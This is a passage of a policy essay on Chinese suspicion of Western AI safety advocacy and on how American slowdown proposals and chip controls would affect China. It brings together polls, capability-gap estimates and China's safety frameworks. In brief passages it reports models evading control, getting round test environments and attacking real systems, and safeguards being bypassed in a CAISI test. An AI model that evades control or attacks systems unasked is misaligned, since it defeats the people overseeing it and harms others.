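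Lily Kuo of the New York Times also reported in late September that warnings of doom seem remote and distinctly Western to many people in China. Other outlets' summaries of her article, which The Straits Times ran as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), disagree about how widespread the suspicion is that American companies use the warnings to slow their Asian competitors. Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ* says this is the prevailing opinion in technology circles as well as the media. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* attributes it only to Chinese media reports.

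One of Kuo's interviewees sounds indifferent rather than suspicious. Jie Cai, who studies AI safety and human-computer interaction at Tsinghua, said that the industry often ignores such discussions because it still considers AI to be at a very early stage. Engineers who ignore Western warnings need not have a view about the motives behind them.

### What the polls measured

Many polls have compared Chinese and American attitudes to AI. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, cite an early Ipsos poll. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reports a KPMG poll run in 47 countries. Qian, in *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, quotes the figures in Stanford's AI Index. The last three rows below come from *Zakaj Kitajsko manj skrbi distopija umetne inteligence kot ZDA?*, a Slovenian summary of a CNN report.

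| Poll | Respondents who ... | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2022 | see more benefits than drawbacks in AI | 78% | 35% |
| KPMG, 2025 | think AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 69% | 35% |
| Stanford AI Index, 2026 | think AI does more good than harm | over 85% | under 45% |
| Ipsos, early 2026 | feel excited about AI products and services | 83% | 33% |
| Morgan Stanley, 2026 | use AI at least once a week | 80% | 54% |
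| Edelman, reported in 2026 | trust their own government to do what is right | 86% | 39% |

None of these questions is about American motives. An optimist who sees little danger in AI might suspect that Americans have another reason for warning about it, but could just as well think they are sincerely mistaken.

Corvino and Li's own poll is more useful because it included questions about a pause in AI development and relations with the United States. In April 2024 they surveyed 1,028 students, split almost equally between Tsinghua and Peking University, through online forums open only to current students. They asked whether the students would support a worldwide halt of six months or more to work on large AI systems. About 43 percent opposed it, 35 percent supported it, and the rest were neutral or unsure. In American polls on similar questions, between 51 and 61 percent supported a pause.

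The 35 percent is close to the 33 percent who wanted a pause in the Chinese online questionnaire a year earlier. Neither group of respondents represents the public. Long before state newspapers attacked the idea, though, a third of the students surveyed at China's two leading universities supported a pause, and a larger share opposed it.

Only 17 percent of the students worried that AI could threaten the human race, and the students ranked it below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics as a likely cause of extinction. They most often ranked surveillance and loss of privacy first among AI's risks. Yet 85 percent thought the Chinese government should regulate AI.

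The survey question closest to the containment view was whether AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". About 61 percent of the students disagreed and 26 percent agreed. Since so few of them feared extinction, they were probably thinking mostly of ordinary harms. Their answers fit poorly with the belief that there is no real danger to cooperate on, but they don't show whether the students think Americans also exploit the danger, since a student could want cooperation and still blame Washington for preventing it.

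Corvino and Li warn that some students may have given the answers they thought the authorities wanted. The survey was anonymous, but students had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid, and the government favours both regulation and cooperation. The answers about a pause are less likely to have been affected, because the government had no obvious position on a pause in April 2024.

Other surveys suggest that the public worries most about work. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* cites a Tencent Research Institute survey of more than 3,000 internet users, in which nearly 80 percent feared that AI would make their professional skills less valuable. In 2025 the People's Daily reported that good jobs and the effects of AI were young people's second-biggest concern, after the cost of housing and living. Someone worried about losing their job to AI might welcome a slowdown in its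 development for reasons unrelated to runaway AI or America.

### Other reasons to reject a slowdown

People can oppose a slowdown without suspecting its advocates of trying to contain China. Zhou Hongyi did so in 2023, and the students who opposed a pause in 2024 might also have had other reasons.

Many in China think the danger from AI is still far away. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but expect it to stay under human control for a long time because they are short of computing power and progress more slowly. Policymakers seem to agree, so they see no reason to slow down now. Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, told reporters that Chinese AI might not yet be powerful enough to create the catastrophic risks that American companies fear. Lin says this opinion is common in the industry.

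If Chan is right, American export controls make the slowdown harder to promote in China. They annoy people, and they keep Chinese laboratories short of the computing power that would bring them closer to the kind of AI that frightens Amodei.

Not everyone agrees that Chinese companies think this way. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says they take human-level AI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. A leaked transcript from May 2026 shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is committed to building human-level AI. Chorzempa thinks Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and then use their solutions. A company with that strategy would welcome the Americans slowing down to do safety research,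 but would gain little by joining them.

The chip shortage may also matter less than it used to. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Alvin Wang Graylin describes it as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", though laboratories still want better chips and their engineers spend a lot of time adapting models to Chinese chips. He also found that export controls and trade blacklists had become a leading grievance.

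Trust in the state is probably more important for the public. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CNN that people in China strongly believe the government will step in if anything goes seriously wrong. Some parents told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because the government would not permit harmful ones. According to Minval Politika, one of Kuo's interviewees wondered how anyone could persuade the Party that a program inside a computer is a threat, when the authorities can cut off electricity to a whole city.

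This confidence doesn't address Amodei's main worry, because an AI system that had copied itself onto computers in other countries would survive a Chinese blackout. NDTV also points out that Chinese law does not require companies to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. But people who trust the state to control AI have little reason to want a slowdown, whatever they think of the Americans who propose one.

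Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate worry is that people will use AI to tear society apart. On 13 September, the day of the first Global Times attack on Amodei, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay about AI. He warned of deepfakes of senior officials, cyberattacks and foreign espionage, and named American models such as Anthropic's Mythos among the dangers, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. Chen distrusts what Americans might do with AI, but he could still believe Anthropic when it says its model is dangerous.

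Some officials may also object to foreigners deciding how fast China develops AI. Su told The News International (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026) that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and is not receptive to a pause designed by American companies. If so, even a fair proposal from a sincere American would fail unless China had helped write it.

The explanation that seems to fit the polls best is enthusiasm for technology. The New York Times attributes this enthusiasm to useful and mostly free products, national pride, and decades in which new technology came with rising incomes. Qian doubts that enthusiasm is the whole explanation. More than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, and she argues that people learned from such upheavals that adapting was the only permissible response. To an outsider, this can look like optimism.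 The state encourages the view that the optimism is real. A week before Amodei's essay, Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) promoted the 69 percent figure and suggested that practical benefits and legal safeguards explained it.

Censorship may hide some of the pessimism. The New York Times reports that censors removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and that state media compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines. China also has no independent unions, which are among AI's most vocal critics in the West. But censors seem to mind discussion of catastrophic risk less than domestic grievances, since all four essays in the GovAI study were freely available. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* also finds that academics, engineers and media commentators are increasingly questioning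 the enthusiasm publicly. Censorship is therefore a poor explanation for why so few people in China call for a slowdown on grounds of catastrophic risk, though it is a stronger reason to distrust polls and online comments in general, because it removes some opinions and makes others safer to express.

Together these explanations could account for most Chinese opposition to a slowdown without the containment view. They do not explain the anger at Amodei in September, after a much friendlier reception in January. His request for tighter controls on China, and the state media's emphasis on it, better explain that change.

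### How common the view is in each group

Officials probably hold the weak version, that Americans use real risks to justify restrictions. Confidence is moderate because officials have complained about American pretexts for years but seldom mentioned AI safety when they did. It is much clearer that the strong version is not the official position. Chan notes that Xi mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in July 2026, and that a senior official at the internet regulator later warned of "extreme loss of control".

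The state newspapers that responded to Amodei in September 2026 mostly argued for the middle version, that his slowdown was chiefly meant to preserve the American lead. We have high confidence in this because their articles are public, but we don't know what their editors privately believe.

Among experts, policy scholars seem more suspicious of AI safety advocacy than computer scientists are. We have moderate confidence in that difference but low confidence in any estimate of how many experts hold the containment view, because the evidence comes from a few prominent people whom reporters or editors chose.

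Distrust of Anthropic was probably common among engineers by September 2026. Confidence in this is moderate, since Lin's interviews and the online comments both support it. Confidence that engineers distrust Western safety advocates as a whole is low, because the technology media they read had reported the advocates' warnings neutrally a few months earlier, and Lin's interviewees were more interested in catching up than in American motives.

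Almost nothing is certain about the wider public's view. Most people probably have no firm opinion on why Americans want to slow AI down, because the worries they report to pollsters are closer to their own lives. This is a low-confidence guess that a single well-worded poll could overturn.

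## Would the proposals of Western safety advocates hold China back?

Some of the proposals would hold China back and others would not. Holding China back can mean slowing Chinese AI or keeping it further behind American AI. A slowdown shared equally by both countries would slow Chinese AI without putting it further behind, but Chinese critics mostly accuse Western advocates of wanting to keep China behind. A proposal can also have effects its advocates did not intend, since a sincere plan can widen the American lead and a cynical one can shrink it.

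### An illustration with a six-month gap

Suppose one country's AI is six months ahead of another's. At its normal pace, the follower would need six months to reach the leader's current level. The table measures the gap in months of progress at that pace. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

| Who slows down | Gap after one year | Follower reaches the leader's present level after |
|---|---|---|
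| Nobody | 6 months' worth | 6 months |
| Both, to half pace | 6 months' worth | 12 months |
| Only the leader, to half pace | None | 6 months |
| The leader to half pace, the follower to a quarter | 9 months' worth | 24 months |

When both run at half pace, neither gains on the other, but the follower waits twice as long for better models. A Chinese official could fairly call that delay a disadvantage, though the leader faces it too. When only the leader slows down, it loses half a month of its lead every month, so the gap closes in twelve months. In the last row, the leader makes six months' progress in a year and the follower makes three, which adds three months to the gap. Amodei's September plan would have this effect if export controls slowed Chinese companies more than American companies slowed themselves.

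These calculations assume that the follower's pace does not depend on the leader's. If half of the follower's progress came from learning from the leader, and the leader halved its pace, the follower would slow to three quarters of its previous pace and the gap would take two years to close instead of one. A follower that learned everything from the leader would slow down as much as the leader and never catch up.

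### How far behind is China?

Most estimates expressed in months put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compares scores on dozens of tests and quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI official. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* includes an estimate from December. Trump gave reporters his own estimate after meeting Xi in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The last column below applies the illustration's arithmetic to each figure.

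| Estimate | Chinese models trail by | China draws level if only the US halves its pace |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 months | after 14 months |
| Epoch AI, smallest and largest gap | 4 and 14 months | after 8 and 28 months |
| CAISI, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | after about 16 months |
| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 months | after 13 months |
| ChinaTalk | 6 to 7 months | after 12 to 14 months |
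| Sacks | 6 to 9 months | after 12 to 18 months |
| Trump | 12 to 24 months | after 24 to 48 months |

Chinese state media tend to give the gap as a percentage. The 2.7 percent that the Global Times cited in September comes from Stanford's AI Index, which said in April that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent and called that the lowest on record. These percentages compare test scores. A small difference in scores can hide a long delay if the best models all score near the top of a test, so estimates in months are more useful for judging a slowdown.

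The gap also varies by field. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, found Moonshot's model significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyberattack tasks. The gap may be growing, too. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

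By Trump's figures for the American lead, US companies could work at half speed for two to four years before China caught up, yet he cites the lead as a reason not to slow down. Sacks, who gave a smaller figure, said that "every month counts". If the gap were close to zero, a slowdown by US companies alone would give China the lead almost immediately, so an American who wanted to contain China would be foolish to propose one.

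All of these numbers measure the gap while American companies run at full speed. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask how large the gap would be if those companies slowed down. They separate the progress Chinese laboratories make with their own chips, talent and data from the progress they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. ChinaTalk compares the second kind to cycling close behind another rider to save energy. It estimates that without this help Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind, about seven months further than they are now.

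MTS Live's *America First* points out that many Americans hold two beliefs that are hard to reconcile, that China copies American models and that China would race ahead if America slowed down. The reverse difficulty arises in Beijing, where the commerce ministry denies that Chinese companies have relied on distilling American models. If the ministry is right, those companies would lose little from slower American progress, so a slowdown would be a poor way to contain them.

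### What each proposal would do

Western safety advocates have proposed very different things, and most of them do not involve holding China back.

| Proposal | Who slows down | Likely effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| US companies slow down alone | American companies, and perhaps Chinese ones indirectly | Shrinks, unless Chinese progress depends heavily on American models |
| US slowdown with tighter export controls | Both, and China probably more | Grows if the controls bite harder than the slowdown |
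| Equal, verified slowdown | Both | Depends on what "equal" means |
| Limits on open-weight models | Hardly anyone, but Chinese companies lose users | Little change in capability |
| Testing and incident reports | Nobody by much | Little change |

ChinaTalk considers two ways American companies could slow down on their own. They could limit the computing power or the AI-run research that goes into new models, and either would shrink their lead. The loss would be limited because each further step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, so it would still have about eight times as much after giving up half.

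Companies could also keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, since capabilities would keep growing inside the laboratories. The delay would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it, because Chinese developers would wait longer for new models to learn from. So a rule that binds only American companies could still slow Chinese AI, and a safety researcher might support it for reasons unrelated to China. A Chinese official might resent that, but China has no obvious claim to early access to another country's untested models.

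**A slowdown joined to tighter controls.** Amodei supports this, and it is the proposal that would clearly hold China back. Zvi, a blogger who worries more about AI than Amodei does, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three chip bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). Zvi supports them too. Anthropic has cited an analysis that puts Huawei's production of computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If those figures are roughly right, tighter controls would set Chinese laboratories back far more than Anthropic's six-week delay set Anthropic back.

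Some Western safety advocates propose a verified slowdown that would apply equally to the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the fullest version, in which the two countries would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, bans research that leads towards superintelligence, and tracks AI chips to detect violations. People could keep using today's AI. The campaign group Pause AI also wants a treaty that China signs, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests a cruder deal that would limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each country builds.

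The same limits can affect the two countries differently. If both countries stopped building data centres, the United States would keep its sixteenfold advantage. If each could add the same amount, the advantage would shrink. For example, if a country with 16 units and a country with one each added 16, they would have 32 and 17. A common ceiling on the size of a training run would restrict American companies first, because they have the chips to reach it. A Chinese negotiator who suspected containment would therefore have good reason to refuse a freeze and accept a ceiling.

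Verifying an agreement on AI can also arouse suspicion. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* explains that a chip, unlike enriched uranium, keeps no physical trace of its use for inspectors to measure. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* therefore calls for governments to develop tools that would let the two countries slow down without trusting each other. But a system that reports where chips are could help American officials find smuggled chips as well as help enforce a treaty. China would be more likely to accept such a system if Chinese experts helped design it and if it also covered American data centres.

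Limits on open-weight models would apply to every country but would fall mainly on Chinese developers, who give away the kind of model that Anthropic and OpenAI keep to themselves. The safety argument for limits applies regardless of nationality, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. Anthropic also cites a CAISI test in which an earlier DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

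Limits would reduce Chinese companies' user numbers and influence more than they would slow their research. The number of models affected would depend on where regulators set the threshold. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI. If a rule applied only above a certain level of dangerous ability, American models would therefore usually reach that level first.

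American policy has so far favoured Chinese open models. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, reports that the Trump administration exempted these models from its secret vetting of frontier models after American technology companies objected to restricting them. Meanwhile, the administration kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks. If Washington were using safety rules to contain China, it would probably not have applied them to Anthropic while exempting a Chinese developer such as Moonshot.

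**Testing and incident reports.** In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for rules like those for aircraft. Outside examiners would test large models for four dangers, the government could block a release, and companies would have to report accidents promptly. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, so some Chinese developers might be exempt because they lack the chips to exceed it. Astral Codex Ten guesses that the next round of demands (outside audits and location checks for chips) would cost American companies "maybe another 1%".

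Chinese companies might have more catching up to do if their government adopted the same rules. Anthropic says that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. But catching up would take only a modest, one-time effort. Gong Ke, who criticized the American calls for a slowdown while in Hong Kong, also wants compulsory incident reports.

### Evidence that American advantage is an aim

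Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is the document that best supports the Chinese critics. The company published it four months before Amodei called for a slowdown. It describes two possible futures. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, and Chinese companies find customers only in "a narrow group of autocracies". In the bad one, China is a few months behind and its cheap models and data centres have spread through poorer countries. To reach the good future, Anthropic recommends tighter chip controls, measures against distillation and more exports of American AI, none of which would require American companies to slow down.

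The paper gives two safety reasons for wanting a US lead. Anthropic thinks that a close race would push companies to skip tests and make governments afraid to regulate. It also supports talks with Chinese experts, and believes they go best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". Both claims may be true, but Anthropic also wants the lead for other reasons, mainly military power and the fear of automated repression, and these take up much more of the paper. A lead in capability could allow more time for testing. The good future the paper describes also involves keeping Chinese companies out of foreign markets, which would not add time for testing and makes more sense as national or commercial strategy than as a safety measure.

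Amodei's June essay is blunter about China. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and could "contain and outcompete" regimes committed to repression. He hoped the whole world would eventually join, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so the Communist Party could join only by changing how it governs. The comparison to a "Cold War playbook" also appears outside Chinese propaganda. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* used the phrase about the June essay three months before the Global Times used it about the September one.

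There are smaller signs elsewhere. In September Amodei wrote, in a passage Qian quotes, that a key part of pacing is to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* lists questions a decision-maker would probably have about a slowdown, including how to slow China down and what America's "best disruption capabilities" are. Although these are questions rather than recommendations, a security official in Beijing would notice them.

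AI safety thinking may also have influenced the chip controls more than American officials said in public in 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling the computing power it needs. It says a general worry in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI became a worry about China in particular, and then a policy of slowing China down. McGuire, who worked on the policy under Biden, gives a slightly different account in CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He says officials expected AI to improve very fast and computing power to matter more and more, which is a theory about national power as much as about safety. But if the Cairo Review is right, Chinese critics have a stronger case about the origins of the controls than the official statements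 suggest.

Commercial interest is easier to show. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine and objects mainly to letting the industry regulate itself. In ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), Brosi Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, calls the September essay an attempt "to hang on to a vanishing market lead".

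Cheap open-weight models threaten that lead. JPMorgan's analysts, whom Qi quotes, wrote that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came close to the American frontier while being free to download. By 80,000 Hours' figures, China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, but a free model can push down a competitor's prices without earning anything. Anthropic would therefore gain from limits on open weights whether or not its safety argument is sound, which is a good reason to want someone else to set those limits.

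### Evidence that containment is not the main aim

Worry about AI is older than the race with China. Amodei says he began working on AI's risks in 2016, long before Chinese models were competitive and before Anthropic existed. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have stopped the leading American companies while Chinese companies were still trying to match GPT-4. This evidence counts heavily against the strong version of the containment view, in which advocates made up the danger. It counts less against the middle version, because someone who has long and sincerely feared AI can still adopt a new plan for partly national reasons.

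Many advocates also ask for terms that would bind the United States. The 2025 treaty proposal and Pause AI's demands both include such terms. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies urged Washington to back international efforts to pace automated AI development. The Center for American Progress says the employees did not define the methods, so the letter committed nobody to chip controls.

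Opposition to chip controls is harder to find among safety advocates. When Washington partly lifted the controls, *alesziegler's quick takes*, a post on a forum popular with people who worry about AI, said the case against lifting them made no sense. But the post also said that many people its author respects thought the decision very bad. Support for the controls seems to be more common, even among people who want a treaty. Supporters need not care which country wins, since anyone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence soon has a reason to keep chips from every country that might try. American law happens to restrict China's supply more easily than America's own. The controls have the same effect on Chinese laboratories as containment would, and they look the same from Beijing.

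Amodei said in early 2026 that he was open to a slowdown that both countries could verify. According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic later said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Amodei has been less clear about how far he would go. Zvi wants him to say whether he would welcome or oppose an indefinite pause that included everyone. In November Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A pause that included those states would address that objection, but he also believes that people can build AI safely and would lose its benefits by waiting.

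The US government's refusal to slow down is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a plot to preserve American power. Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause", and Trump said after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". But at the end of September Trump signed an accord with six technology companies that commits them to internal controls and outside audits, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord is voluntary and does not limit anyone's pace.

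Washington has rejected the part of Amodei's plan that would burden American companies but kept the part that burdens Chinese ones. By early December, Chinese laboratories faced chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, while no law required an American company to slow down. An observer in Beijing who judged by results would see a policy much like containment. Amodei did not choose this outcome, but he supported the controls whether or not the slowdown came with them.

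### The opposite charge in Washington

The Chinese press accused Amodei of trying to hold China back, while Trump accused critics of AI of helping it. On 14 September he wrote of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to The National's *Trump blasts AI critics but may meet tech leaders* (2026). Zee News' *Trump vs. Silicon Valley* quotes more of his posts, in which he mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" and warned "Treasonists" to beware. Part of his complaint was about local opposition to data centres, which has little to do with Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, thought Amodei had asked for too little, and said that someone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes.

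The two governments are describing different proposals. Trump's charge applies to a slowdown by American companies alone, which would let China catch up if Chinese progress did not depend on American models. The Global Times' charge applies to a slowdown with tighter export controls, which would leave China further behind. Neither charge applies to an equal slowdown that both sides can verify. The remaining worry would be cheating, which each government could suspect of the other without believing that the plan was designed against it.

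The two suspicions also reinforce each other, because each government can use the other's refusal to justify its own. Bessent's reason for not pausing was that "the Chinese won't pause". Trump said that Xi had just announced China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI, though Zee News reports that at a BRICS summit Xi had called for international rules based on consensus. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that Trump had refused even though the summit had made some progress.

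This puts Western advocates in a difficult position, because what reassures Washington alarms Beijing, and vice versa. Amodei has to persuade Washington that America would keep its lead during a slowdown, so he promises to protect the lead and calls for tighter controls. The Global Times then quotes those promises as proof of his real purpose. An advocate who stopped calling for controls to win a hearing in Beijing would confirm Trump's suspicion. Amodei openly wants America to stay ahead, so criticism from both sides does not prove that he is neutral. Given these pressures, though, some of his language about China may be meant to win over Americans, and a reader cannot easily tell how much.

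### Does a lead make restraint possible?

Several Western writers who share Amodei's fears think he makes cooperation harder. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed with him about export controls but did not believe that an "aggressively adversarial framing" would lead to good outcomes. International relations scholars call the underlying problem a security dilemma: one country takes a step it considers defensive, its rival sees a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. The lead Amodei wants in order to allow time for caution could push Beijing to spend more on chips and take more risks with its models.

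The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to discuss loss of control separately from distillation and chips. They would not need to trust each other, because a rogue system that caused nationwide chaos could also threaten the Communist Party's rule. The think tank suspects that Beijing is more afraid of an American laboratory rushing out a dangerous model than of Chinese companies doing so. If so, an American slowdown would serve China's own interests, even if an American rival proposed it.

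Amodei replies with a sound but limited argument that companies can be careful only if they have a lead. If a competitor is one month behind, a company that delays two months for testing loses first place, so its managers will be tempted to skip the tests. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei defended export controls as a way to keep democracies at the forefront of AI. In September 2026, he wrote that a larger lead also gives democracies "breathing room" to slow down.

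A lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. Amodei has promised both to slow down and to keep the lead. He can keep both promises if the controls slow China enough, but then much of the burden of caution falls on China. The present lead may already be large enough to allow a slowdown. Zvi thinks it is larger than Amodei suggests, and ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its companies without losing first place and without waiting for an agreement. Alberto also thinks a slowdown would not have to end the West's dominance, because China is too far behind. If they are right, American companies could slow down first, without tighter controls. They would lose some of their lead, and Chinese officials would find it much harder to describe the slowdown as containment.

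## Has the suspicion changed how China handles AI risk at home?

Chinese officials' safety documents have become more specific as the quarrel with Washington has worsened, which suggests that distrust of Western advocates has not put officials off the subject of AI risk. The distrust shows in what officials count as a risk and in how Chinese safety advocates phrase their arguments, but it is hard to find any work on loss of control that it has stopped.

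### Three editions of the safety framework

TC260, the standards committee under China's internet regulator, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. In the first edition, TC260 put loss of control last in its list of risks, under ethics, and described it as a possible future risk.

According to CNA, the 2025 drafters added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and they made preventing loss of control a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including "AI breaking loose". In an appendix, the drafters asked for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The drafters also suggested circuit breakers and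 "one-click control" for extreme situations.

In the preface to the 2026 edition, TC260 writes that AI already shows a tendency to accelerate itself, with models that optimize and recursively improve themselves. It thinks people should watch whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what humans can foresee and control. It also warns that an AI agent with a legitimate task could decide by itself to attack other computer systems and, in a serious case, cause widespread damage without warning.

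| Edition | Loss of control | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Last entry in the list of risks; a future possibility | Not among the listed risks |
| September 2025 | A governing principle, with emergency shut-offs | A sudden "leap" in intelligence |
| September 2026 | Principle kept; reported cases of models evading control | A trend that is already visible |

On 1 September 2026, eleven days before Amodei's essay, Wang Lihong of China's internet regulator had already asked for particular vigilance over frontier models that get round their test environments and attack real systems.

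The framework is not binding. Its drafters still call innovation the first priority, and they ask for vigilance about self-improvement without proposing a limit on it. Sheehan and Singer think the 2025 edition was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, though the framework's official English translation means it could also be a show for foreigners. The regulator released that edition during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition came out at the same annual event.

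The drafters have added little about American restrictions since the start. Their supply-chain warning now also covers services, which fits Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers, but it is still very short.

The rivalry shows more clearly in an appendix on trustworthy AI. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a South Korean commentary, notes that the appendix's principles include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. These are odd criteria for trustworthy software. The commentary also compares the drafters' rules for AI agents to personnel management. Each agent gets an identity, as few permissions as possible and a human who approves risky operations, and it loses its credentials when it is retired. An American company could adopt these rules without making important changes to them.

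### Binding rules and the unfinished AI law

Parts of the framework have become rules. Four months after the first edition, TC260 drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by the following autumn. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. According to CNA, their policy requires developers to better detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Officials have also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, says it would be the first in the world.

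A general AI law has moved more slowly. Singer and Sheehan trace discussion of such a law to the years before ChatGPT, when Chinese leaders were confident about their technology. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) translates an unofficial draft by a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Two years later, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reported that the government had become much more cautious than the academics, and that the regulator preferred yearly updates of the framework to new binding laws.

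China Daily (2025) reported that officials at a November 2025 meeting were still calling for legal "red lines and high lines" for AI. Li Mingzheng, a vice-minister of justice, told the meeting that development and security must advance together. Officials are still discussing where to draw the lines, so they are probably not close to passing a law.

Suspicion of Western safety advocates doesn't explain the delay well, because the government lost its enthusiasm for new AI laws well before state media began attacking those advocates. In one case, fear of America seems to have made Chinese rules stricter. NDTV reports that Anthropic's Mythos model worried Beijing, and that officials have since issued warnings about rogue agents and drafted a cybercrime law. The draft would require companies to monitor their models and prevent people from using them to write malicious code.

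### A safety institute with "development" in its name

In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. They called it China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts "development" before "safety" and ends with "research network" rather than "association".

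The word order in the institute's Chinese name matches the Party's usual phrase, "development and security". It was also prudent, since the leadership's immediate priority was growth and an institute named for safety alone could have looked like an obstacle. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found a similar balance in the choice of members. They were surprised that an industrial research centre under the industry ministry was included, and suggest it may be there to represent development interests.

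The government already listened to the founders, who include Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, and Western forums had helped make AI safety a respectable subject in China. When Britain and America created safety institutes, the group could offer Beijing a way to take part in the international discussion. It proposed a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to build a new agency or choose among competing ones. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls this design political pragmatism.

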